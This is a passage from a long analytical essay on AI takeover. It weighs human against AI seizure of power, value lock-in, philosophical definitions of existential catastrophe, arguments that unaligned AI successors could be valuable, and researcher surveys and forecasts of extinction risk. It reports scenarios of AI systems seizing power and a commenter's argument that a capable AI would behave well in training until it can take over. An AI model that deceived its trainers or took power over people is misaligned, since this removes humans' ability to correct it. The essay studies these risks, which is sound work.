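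Such long forecasts deserve little confidence. Holden Karnofsky, who made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. Robin Hanson agreed with most of an earlier book by MacAskill, but his review, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, focuses on value lock-in, where he disagrees. MacAskill isn't confident either. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by noting that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that constant change in the past is compatible with stability later, but not that history has a stable state to reach.

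Doubts about the very long run are good reasons not to say that humanity has lost forever. However, a regime can be a final defeat for the people who live under it even if it eventually falls. One that lasts 300 years outlives everyone who was alive when it began, along with their grandchildren.

### Is a human takeover better or worse than an AI takeover?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) questions whether a human ruler would be better than an AI one. People who define defeat as a loss of human control usually assume that a human ruler would be better.

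Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI system. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a person. He therefore expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than most humans do.

But how good AI or human rulers would be on average matters less than which of them would actually take over. Suppose we score the futures that different rulers would create. Out of ten possible AI systems, eight score 8 and two score −10, for an average of 4.4. Out of ten possible humans, eight score 4 and two score −3, for an average of 2.6. The AI systems are better on average, but if only the worst two in each group would seize power, an AI takeover scores −10 and a human one −3. These scores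 are invented, but Davidson makes the same point with a graph. Nobody knows much about what future AI systems will value, so the worst of them could be very bad.

Davidson then qualifies this by saying that whether an AI system seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it accepts correction and respects other people's rights. Training could fail to make a system accept correction but still give it mostly good aims. If half of the AI systems that seized power were of the kind that scores 8, the average AI takeover would score −1, which is better than the human one.

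Davidson also thinks that humans who seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and that some would torture people out of sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely for AI. But a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to mistreat anyone. His biggest worry about his argument is that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, and very little on kindness. Such systems might fill the future with things that have no value to people. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

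Many of the LessWrong replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* focus on how hard alignment is. One commenter thought that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because hard alignment makes an AI takeover both more likely and worse. Another argued that a capable AI system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, since good behaviour earns rewards and keeps it safe until it can take over. If so, the kindness of today's systems is little evidence of what a more capable one would do with power.

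A critic of Davidson argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone than a human one, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Someone else replied that no human has ever had absolute power. Even Hitler needed other people, and a dictator who didn't might replace nearly everyone with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and smarter. The critic answered that people mostly want things such as love or fear from other people, and wouldn't be satisfied with substitutes. He added that a world under a tyrant can still improve, but after extinction "that chance is gone forever."

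That last point is the strongest reason to prefer a human ruler, but it holds only if the tyranny can end. One commenter listed weaknesses that have made tyrants easier to live with or outlast, such as the need for sleep, a limited lifespan and a single body that an assassin can reach. Another replied that advanced AI might remove all of these. If it did, the two kinds of takeover would differ only in whether people were alive and how the ruler treated them.

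The two sides also disagree about whether a future without humans could be valuable. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that AI systems could drive humanity to extinction and still build a flourishing civilisation. MacAskill doesn't go that far, and suspects most of his readers will think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. But he notes that this is a judgement about which civilisation would be better, not whether there will be one, and that futures under different human rulers could also differ enormously.

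Davidson's conclusion seems too optimistic about AI, since his main evidence is how systems behaved while people could still correct them. But he is right that the answer depends on which human and which AI system. One commenter concluded from this that if a company's security is poor, whoever was willing to steal its systems may end up commanding them, and that person is likely to be worse than someone who gained control lawfully.

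### Telling a final defeat from an ordinary one

"Humans remain in control" is therefore too weak a test of safety, because the human seizure passes it. A better test would be how many people have to agree before AI systems will act against everyone else. That number is one in the human seizure, but more than 200 if an automated army obeys only orders that a president, a judge and a majority of a 400-seat parliament have all approved. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends safeguards that would raise this number, such as checking systems for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest ones, and having governments buy from more than one supplier.

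Some people would object to the test for the opposite reason. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems that can change their values in response to moral arguments. He thinks this would be much better than locking in people's current values. If he is right, human control isn't necessary for a good future, and the case where a few people seize control shows that it isn't sufficient either.

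"We have lost control" can also be too strong. People who campaign for AI regulation may feel they have lost control after an election brings in a government that opposes it, but they can try again. Even some dictatorships are temporary. The generals who seized power in Argentina in 1976 gave it up in 1983, after losing a war and mismanaging the economy.

A defeat is final if no one outside the ruling group can still remove the group or change its course against its will. Outsiders might do so through an election, a strike, a mutiny or a foreign army, provided the rulers can't take that means away before anyone uses it. The possibility that a ruler will have a change of heart doesn't make a defeat less final, because the people who lost can't make it happen.

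It also matters whether those means are shrinking. Suppose an opposition party has a 40 percent chance of winning each election. It has only about an 8 percent chance of losing five in a row, and it will almost certainly win eventually. But if the government uses each term to halve the opposition's chances, from 40 percent to 20, then 10, and so on, the opposition has about a 39 percent chance of never winning again. The first defeat looks the same in both cases, so observers should pay less attention to who won than to what the winners do to courts, election officials and the command of the army's AI systems.

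By this standard, the human seizure of power is a final defeat for everyone except the leader. They can do no more than plead, even though no AI has taken over or is out of control. MacAskill concedes that a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about how to use it, so the future is not entirely settled. He thinks both are unlikely, because dictators tend to want to stay in power and they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

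Whether humanity as a whole has lost depends on whether the leader ever dies and what happens then. If the AI systems obey nobody else, the leader's death may start a dangerous struggle to command them, but it may also give people a chance to restore shared government. If the leader never dies, or leaves the systems with instructions to keep everything as it is, that chance may never come. The time to prevent this is before the seizure of power, while the leader still needs soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

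## Whether losing control means losing what matters

In the benign takeover, people can never regain power, but they are healthy and safe and spend their days largely as they please. Whether they have lost depends partly on why control is valuable. Control might matter only because it helps people get other things, such as food, safety and time with their friends. Or it might matter in itself, in which case people who lost it would be worse off even if they kept everything else.

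An airline passenger doesn't mind that she can't fly the plane, as long as it lands safely. But few adults would want a guardian to choose their job and their spouse, even one who chose better than they would. To find out whether someone values control in itself, we could ask them to compare two societies in which everyone lives exactly the same life. In one, people voted for the laws they live under. In the other, a ruler imposed the same laws and would have done so whatever people wanted. If they have no preference, they value control only for its results. If they prefer the first society, they may value control in itself, or they may suspect that the ruler will change his mind.

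### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Philosophers who define existential catastrophe usually describe what humanity would lose and don't mention control. The simplest definition is human extinction, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider it too narrow. They imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took power, long before the extinction.

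Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

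Neither definition requires *Homo sapiens* to be in charge. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes Ord explaining that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude our successors or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. So in principle, AI systems could fulfil humanity's potential after people had lost control.

"Potential" is harder to define than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings:

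- Potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation might put everyone back together, atom by atom. On this reading, humanity's potential might never fall at all.
- It could be the value we should expect if humanity took the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this because many catastrophes are bad precisely because we don't expect humanity to do that.
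- It could be expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added together. Greaves prefers this meaning.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

Daniel Dewey's suggestion that existential risk is a reduction in the number of available options comes closer to the idea of control. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, who mentions the suggestion, thinks it would end up measuring physical facts, such as how many particles someone has and how many ways they can arrange them. That seems right, because people care much more about some options than others. A person who can no longer buy a thousand brands of soap but keeps the right to vote has fewer options,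 but has lost little that matters.

### A fall from 90 percent to 30 percent

The definitions give different results for events that make a good future much less likely but still possible. Suppose a very good future is worth 100, the only alternative is as bad as extinction and worth 0, and an event cuts the chance of the good future from 90 percent to 30 percent. Expected value falls from 90 to 30, a loss of two thirds. But if potential means the value of the best possible future, it is still 100.

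Greaves makes the expected-value definition more precise. An event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − value of immediate extinction)

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90 percent for α, but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. The event in our example costs 60 points. With α at 50 percent, the threshold is 45 points, so the event is an existential catastrophe. With α at 90 percent, the threshold is 81 points, so it isn't. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and every value and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

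The result also depends on what people would get instead of the very good future. Suppose the alternative is a comfortable life under AI rule, worth 70 instead of 0. The same event would then reduce expected value from 97 to 79, a loss of less than a fifth, which is below both thresholds. If the alternative were a cruel dictatorship worth −50, expected value would fall from 85 to −5, and the event would be worse than extinction.

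### When someone else might still recover

Other actors may still have a small chance of undoing a takeover. Suppose a coalition of governments has a 2 percent chance of trying, and a 50 percent chance of success if it tries. The chance of recovery is then 1 percent. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will probably last until humanity dies out, though people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. She thinks the dictatorship is still an existential catastrophe despite that chance.

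Cotton-Barratt and Ord found that Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer in a case like this. If the dictatorship isn't an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event that people want to prevent. If it is one, and people later escape, the "permanent" loss was not permanent. Ord's later definition avoids the problem by stipulation. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, it includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", provided that very little of humanity's potential remains.

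The table compares these definitions with one from Greaves, which is based on the value people actually lose, regardless of what anyone expected at the time. The table assumes a 90 percent chance of a very good future before each event.

| Definition | The chance falls to 30% | The chance falls to 1% | It falls to 1%, but people later recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
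| Bostrom's | Probably no catastrophe | Unclear | Hard to call the loss permanent |
| Ord's | No catastrophe, since too much potential remains | Catastrophe | Catastrophe when it happened, despite the recovery |
| Expected value | Catastrophe if losing half is enough | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, then an equally dramatic gain |
| Value actually lost | Nobody can be sure yet | Nobody can be sure yet | No catastrophe |

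Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a dramatic gain of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They also accept that the same people could suffer two existential catastrophes. If a takeover lowered the chance of a good future from 90 percent to 1 percent, and the coalition's break-up then lowered it to zero, each event would destroy all or nearly all of the chance that remained. Preventing the takeover would still be far more important, because it would lower the chance by 89 percentage points, compared with 1 for the break-up.

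The expected-value definition barely distinguishes between a coalition that can't act and one that almost certainly won't. If potential were defined by the best possible course of action, half of it would remain, because the coalition would have a 50 percent chance if it tried. The expected value is only 1. The smaller number is a better forecast, though the larger one is useful for persuading the governments to try.

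Greaves also distinguishes a catastrophe from its discovery. In her example of "secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. A resistance movement still hopes to win, although it no longer can. Suppose its members reasonably believe they have a 40 percent chance, and then find proof that they have none. Their estimate of the future's value would then fall sharply, even though the catastrophe happened years earlier, when the dictatorship became permanent.

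Greaves avoids dating the catastrophe to the discovery that a dictatorship is locked in by asking what the discovery would cause. Finding proof of lock-in doesn't make the dictatorship any more permanent, so she doesn't count the discovery as a catastrophe. She admits that someone could reasonably call it one. But her method is better for deciding when people lost, because otherwise a government could delay the date of its loss by refusing to read the evidence.

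### Which kinds of disempowerment are bad if people live well

Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement but mostly leaves aside how bad they are. Incapacitation is the easiest to judge, since people who can't get food or make friends are not living well. But an incapacitated person could still have a pleasant life if his keepers supplied every pleasure while choosing his home, work and companions. He would lack the capacity to build such a life himself. In the benign takeover, people spend their days largely as they please, so they have kept most of this capacity.

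Domination is more difficult. Bales cites the philosophers Philip Pettit and Robert Sparrow (*Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*) for the view that one party can dominate another just by being able to control it, whether or not it ever does. On this view, a master dominates his slave even if he never gives an order. The people in the benign takeover depend in the same way on their rulers' continued goodwill, so their comfort doesn't free them from domination.

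Bales discusses two narrower views of domination that he finds in the work of the philosopher Amy Allen. On the first, power over people is domination unless the powerful use it for those people's benefit. The second requires only that people do benefit, whatever the purpose. If AI rulers kept people healthy only because healthy people are easier to manage, that would be domination on the first view but not on the second. Bales would also call it domination, and would weigh that harm against the benefits.

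AI rulers could make domination less severe by limiting their own power. Bales suggests that a group of AI systems might build institutions that stop its members from controlling people, or that make any such control legitimate. For example, a thousand AI systems might each guard part of the food supply, under rules that let any one of them block an order to withhold food. People would be safer if a single ruler turned against them, but they would still have no say in the rules.

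In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps control of most of Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People could govern themselves on Earth and still be disenfranchised, because they would have no influence over nearly everything that happens. Bales notes that some people would not call this disempowerment, and thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is morally desirable.

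Disenfranchisement might even be fair. If the AI systems had moral status (if their interests mattered for their own sake) and greatly outnumbered people, they might be entitled to most of the influence. In a society of 10 billion people and 990 billion such systems, an equal vote for everyone would give people 1 percent of the votes. Bales adds that even if this arrangement would be fair once the systems existed, people might have good reason not to create them.

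Incapacitation is bad on nearly any view. Domination and disenfranchisement can be bad even when people live well, but only if people's standing or influence matters apart from their welfare.

### The case that a takeover need not be a loss

To someone who cares about the welfare of all minds, who rules doesn't matter in itself. Greaves points out that, from an impartial point of view, another kind of being could replace humans without a catastrophe if it had the intelligence and capacity for experience that make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even if AI systems that felt nothing took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the systems created many other beings with very good lives. This would be little comfort to people who were about to die, but it follows from counting everyone's welfare equally.

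In a 2018 post, later examined in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano asked which misaligned AI systems would make good successors. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor must be worth more than 90, which is a very demanding standard for a system that doesn't share its makers' goals.

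When asked to guess about misaligned AI in general, Christiano estimated that the value of such systems flourishing on their own terms would make up for 25 percent of the expected value people lose by building them. He was very unsure, and said that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent. If 25 percent is right, three quarters of the loss would remain. Measured against the value of a future with aligned AI, that loss would be an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent.

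Christiano distinguishes between an AI that deserves moral concern and an AI whose goals are worth achieving. A conscious AI might be able to suffer, which would be a good reason not to mistreat it, but it might also want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. He thinks comparing AI systems to children makes people too optimistic, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. If PepsiCo were automated, we could avoid being cruel to it and still not want it to run the universe.

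*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people undervalue these systems because they picture a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A real misaligned AI might have much more familiar goals. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that such systems will probably be conscious and will share many human moral concepts, since they will learn from human writing. He would be happy to give them legal standing and some control of the future, as people do with their children.

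We know people are conscious and don't know whether AI systems would be, but that is a weak reason to dismiss an AI future altogether. Suppose AI systems have a 70 percent chance of being conscious and, if they are, would create one and a half times as much welfare as people would. If a human future is worth 100, theirs has an expected value of 105. Nobody knows whether either assumption is remotely correct, so the calculation shows only that doubts about consciousness don't settle whether an AI future would be worse.

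Barnett's comparison of AI systems to children also doesn't support a takeover. Children gain influence gradually, under laws that protect their parents, and they don't usually lock their parents out of every decision. A society could give AI systems some control of the future without letting them take all of it.

In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) questions whether people should want complete control over AI. Discussions of AI usually assume that more control is good and losing it is bad, but Nyholm points out that we don't think this about control in general. Self-control is usually good, and perhaps good in itself, but control over other people is often wrong, as in slavery. If some AI systems were persons, or closely resembled them, complete control over them might be wrong too. Chin and colleagues report a reply by Vacek, who thinks people should have limited but considerable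 control over AI systems. Parents, after all, have a good deal of control over young children without wronging them.

Nyholm's argument is a reason for people to give up some control over AI systems, but it does not give those systems a right to control people. If controlling other persons is morally suspect, so is a benign takeover, because the AI systems would rule people without their consent.

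Carlsmith raises a related worry in a series of essays about otherness and control. Many people fear AI because a powerful agent whose values differed even slightly from theirs might create a future they would find worthless. Carlsmith observes that this reasoning could also apply to other humans, whose values might turn out to be different once they had enormous power and time to reflect. Someone who followed the reasoning consistently might end up wanting to control everybody. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the norms that let people with different values live together, such as tolerance and respect for one another's boundaries. But an AI that seizes power breaks these norms, so they are a reason to treat AI systems decently but not to welcome a takeover.

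People may also be unable to both control AI systems and treat them well. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting misaligned ones threaten humanity. The tests and restrictions that keep people safe from a dangerous system could seriously wrong a harmless one. We could avoid this choice by not creating such systems until we understand them better.

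### Why good treatment today is not enough

In the benign takeover, we assume that the rulers treat people well. People actually living under such rulers could not take this for granted, because they would have only the rulers' behaviour to judge by.

Suppose that before a takeover, people think there is a 20 percent chance that the AI systems care about them. Systems that care will treat people well, and systems that don't care have an even chance of doing so for the first ten years, perhaps because they still need human workers. After ten good years, the probability that the systems care has risen only to one third (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4)). There is still a two-thirds chance that they don't care and may turn on people once people are no longer useful to them.

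The rulers could also make people content by changing what they want. Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs. For Chin and colleagues, control includes deciding what to want as well as getting it. If the rulers chose people's goals for them, surveys might show perfect satisfaction but be poor evidence of whether people were better off.

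Because of this uncertainty, even a takeover that turns out well could count as an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. Suppose the future is worth 60 in expectation without a takeover. If one takeover in 20 produces rulers who create a future worth 80, and the rest produce a future worth nothing, the expected value after a takeover is 4. People who learned only that AI systems had seized power would conclude that 93 percent of the expected value was gone. If their takeover was the one in 20 that turns out well, they would later find that the future was worth 80, more than the 60 expected without a takeover. Under the definition based on value actually lost, there would never have been a catastrophe.

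Even rulers who start with good values can make mistakes. Suppose they have a 1 percent chance in each century of making a disastrous one, such as adopting a mistaken theory of what makes life worth living. The chance of getting through 100 centuries without such a disaster is about 37 percent. If people could correct nine out of ten of these mistakes in time, the chance would be about 90 percent. In this example, the power to correct mistakes is very valuable even to someone who cares only about results.

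But people in control make mistakes too. If humanity governed itself with a 2 percent chance of disaster in each century, its chance of lasting 100 centuries would be about 13 percent, which is worse than under the fallible AI rulers. The argument from mistakes therefore supports shared power more than human power. Under shared power, unlike in the benign takeover, AI systems could advise people or restrain them from doing something disastrous, but people could still overrule or replace the systems.

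Christiano also wants to keep options open. Even if people knew how to build a misaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because people couldn't undo a takeover. With an aligned AI, they could go on thinking before making any irreversible decision, including whether to hand over power.

Self-government may have value that none of these calculations include. People who make laws together treat one another as equals, and can take pride in what they achieve and responsibility for what goes wrong. Adults under kind rulers might be very happy, but they would be roughly in the position of well-loved children who could never grow up to make decisions for themselves.

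One objection is that most people have little influence now. Hardly anyone among the world's 8 billion people can change the direction of civilisation alone, and people who live under dictators can't even vote their rulers out. For them, the benign takeover would replace a bad ruler with a better one. The takeover would therefore take very little influence from any one person, but people together would lose the power to end a dictatorship or build a democracy anywhere on Earth.

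### Where the argument from lost control fails

People often move directly from "we cannot regain control" to "we have lost". Written out in full, the argument needs several more premises:

1. People can never regain control.
2. If people can never regain control, they can do nothing to make an acceptable future more likely.
3. **If people can do nothing to make an acceptable future more likely, the future will be unacceptable.**
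4. If the future will be unacceptable and people can do nothing about it, they have lost.

Therefore, people have lost.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but the premise in bold is false in the benign takeover, at least for anyone who thinks a healthy, safe and largely free life is acceptable. The mistake is to infer a bad outlook from a lack of influence. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence on her operation, but it may still succeed.

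There are two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that the future will *probably* be unacceptable if people can't influence it. This may well be true of most takeovers, and it is a good reason to prevent them, but it needs evidence about what AI rulers would value and how they would behave, which the inability to regain control doesn't provide. The second is to say that no future is acceptable unless people govern themselves. This makes the bold premise true in the benign takeover, but only by making self-government part of what "acceptable" means.

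The argument fails at an earlier step in some of the other cases. If escaped copies have spread but governments could still shut down the networks, people can regain control. If rival AI systems hold most of the power, people may be unable to regain control but still able to bargain for a decent future, so the second premise is false.

"Loss of control" is still a useful warning, because people can often recognise it without first agreeing about what is valuable. Greaves discusses the general method of replacing a term that involves a value judgement with a more descriptive one that picks out the important cases. She cautions that the choice of descriptive term depends on the chooser's beliefs, so people with different beliefs may find that the two terms cover different events. If nearly every permanent loss of control would ruin the future, treating loss of control and a ruined future as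 the same will rarely mislead anyone, although a benign takeover is one exception.

### Whether the benign takeover is a defeat

The answer depends on which view of value is correct.

| What matters | Have people lost? |
|---|---|
| The welfare of people alive at the time | No, as long as the rulers go on treating them well |
| The welfare of all present and future minds | It depends on what the rulers do with the rest of the future |
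| Welfare and self-government, each to some degree | They have lost something important, though perhaps not most of what matters |
| Self-government above all | Yes, permanently |

Someone who cares only about the people alive at the time might even welcome the takeover. If those people would otherwise have faced a high risk of war or disease, they could be much better off under AI rule. The expected-value definition also allows a takeover to be good. A benign takeover that raised the expected value of the future from 30 to 80 would be a eucatastrophe, even though people had lost all their power.

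Someone who cares about all future minds would need to know more about the case to decide whether what matters has been lost. Suppose a good future on Earth alone is worth 1, and a good civilisation across the galaxy would be worth 1,000. If the rulers look after people on Earth but waste the rest of the galaxy, about 99.9 percent of the possible value is lost. If they fill the galaxy with beings who live well, almost none of it is lost. People on Earth might notice no difference between these outcomes.

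For someone who values both welfare and self-government, how much is lost in a benign takeover depends on the weight they give each. If self-government makes up a tenth of the value of a good future and nothing else changes, people have lost a tenth of that value. The takeover would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's lower threshold only if self-government made up more than half. Few people who say they value democracy have had to put a number on it. Some would refuse to, because they regard self-government as a right that no amount of comfort can replace, and they would see even a benign takeover as a final defeat.

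The mixed view seems the most plausible. People in the benign takeover have suffered a permanent loss, since they live at the mercy of rulers they never accepted and have no say in where civilisation goes. But they still have health, safety, friendship and most of their everyday freedom, and many people under human governments have had much less. They have not lost everything that matters, though it would still be unsafe for people today to risk a takeover in the hope of getting rulers like these.

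## How the definition changes surveys and forecasts

If the benign takeover happened, a forecast of human extinction would be wrong but a forecast of a permanent loss of human power would be right. Yet people often quote both kinds of forecast as estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom.

Even forecasts of the same outcome can be hard to compare, because they may use different time limits and conditions. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI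 reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may still be no more pessimistic than Irving. If he thought there was a 40 percent chance of no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and no danger otherwise, his overall estimate would be 28 percent.

### What AI researchers think the risk is

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish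 less at these venues.

The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 survey's wording as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The means are higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers.

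The question joins extinction and disempowerment with "or", so nobody can tell how much of the answer belongs to each. A researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance of disempowerment gives the same answer as one who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, although 5 percent was the median for both outcomes together.

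The word "similarly" is also ambiguous. The benign takeover counts if disempowerment only has to be as permanent as extinction, but many people would say it doesn't count if disempowerment also has to be about as bad. Whether the human seizure counts is just as unclear, since one member of the human species would have more power than anyone in history.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

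The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) put three versions of this question to different, randomly chosen groups of respondents.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
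| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a time limit lowered the mean risk estimate slightly, as it should. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, a review of the results, thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

Respondents asked about disasters caused by people's inability to control future AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about disasters caused by future AI advances in general. Yet the first kind can't be more likely, because the second includes it, along with disasters in which someone keeps full control of the AI systems, such as a war fought with AI weapons. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question, and some of the gap may be chance. But it probably also arose because the narrower question suggests how the disaster might happen, which makes it easier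 to imagine. Psychologists have found that people sometimes rate a detailed story as more likely than the general event it belongs to.

Wording can change forecasts a lot even when the meaning hardly changes. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the difference between the two events can't explain most of the 56-year gap.

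Portfolio doesn't report separate 2024 results for each version of the extinction question. The mean for all three was 18.2 percent, almost the same as for the general version. Wording may still have mattered, because high answers to the version about control and low answers to the version about the next 100 years could cancel out in the mean. They nearly did in 2023, when the two versions averaged about 17 percent.

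Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI outperformed people at every task. About 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. The gap is only weak evidence that some researchers think people could lose power without the outcome being extremely bad, because the questions also differed in other ways.

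All three versions leave out much of what worries researchers. In the 2024 survey, around 70 percent thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers measure concern rather than probability. Still, someone who asked only about AI that escapes human control would miss authoritarian control, which worried more respondents and is the danger closest to a human seizure of power.

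### Twenty percent against a tenth of one percent

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group was made up of experts who were worried about it, and the other of sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

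The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The institute counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe, so none of the five invented cases would qualify as described. When it asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the median was 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics, a difference of a third rather than a factor of more than 160.

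The institute changed both the outcome and the period, so it isn't obvious which change brought the groups together. At a constant yearly risk, the sceptics' 0.12 percent by 2100 would grow to only about 1.6 percent over 1,000 years. They gave 30 percent, so they must have thought that the risk would be much higher in later centuries, or that outcomes short of extinction and collapse were much more likely, or both. The worried group's 20 percent by 2100 would grow to about 94 percent at a constant rate, far more than the 40 percent they gave. They evidently thought that most of the danger would come early, and that people who survived it would be much safer afterwards.

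80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights how seriously some sceptics took the risk over the longer period. But they still disagreed with the worried group about the risk this century, which matters most to anyone deciding what to do now. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

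### Splitting one estimate into parts

Christiano avoided some of these problems in 2023 by estimating several outcomes separately. He put the chance of an irreversibly worse future at 46 percent, including 22 percent for takeover. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* splits the 22 percent into a 15 percent chance that AI built by people takes over and a 7 percent chance that it doesn't but builds smarter AI that eventually does.

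Christiano also gave a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points and other causes for 9. A reporter who wanted a single number for his views could accurately quote 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent. Adding the 22 percent for takeover to the 20 percent for mass death would double-count takeovers in which most people die. His estimates imply a 31 percent chance of takeover, mass death or both.

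In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He sounds more worried than he did when he gave a percentage, but we can't calculate by how much because "meaningful risk" isn't a number.

The same person's forecast can sound calm or alarming depending on which outcomes it counts. *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and perhaps an 8 percent chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. It uses "p(doom)" only for the 2.6 percent, which leaves out about three quarters of the total.

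Carlsmith estimated the risk step by step in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He considered the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. People can build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and have advanced skills, at a price they can afford (65 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
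3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
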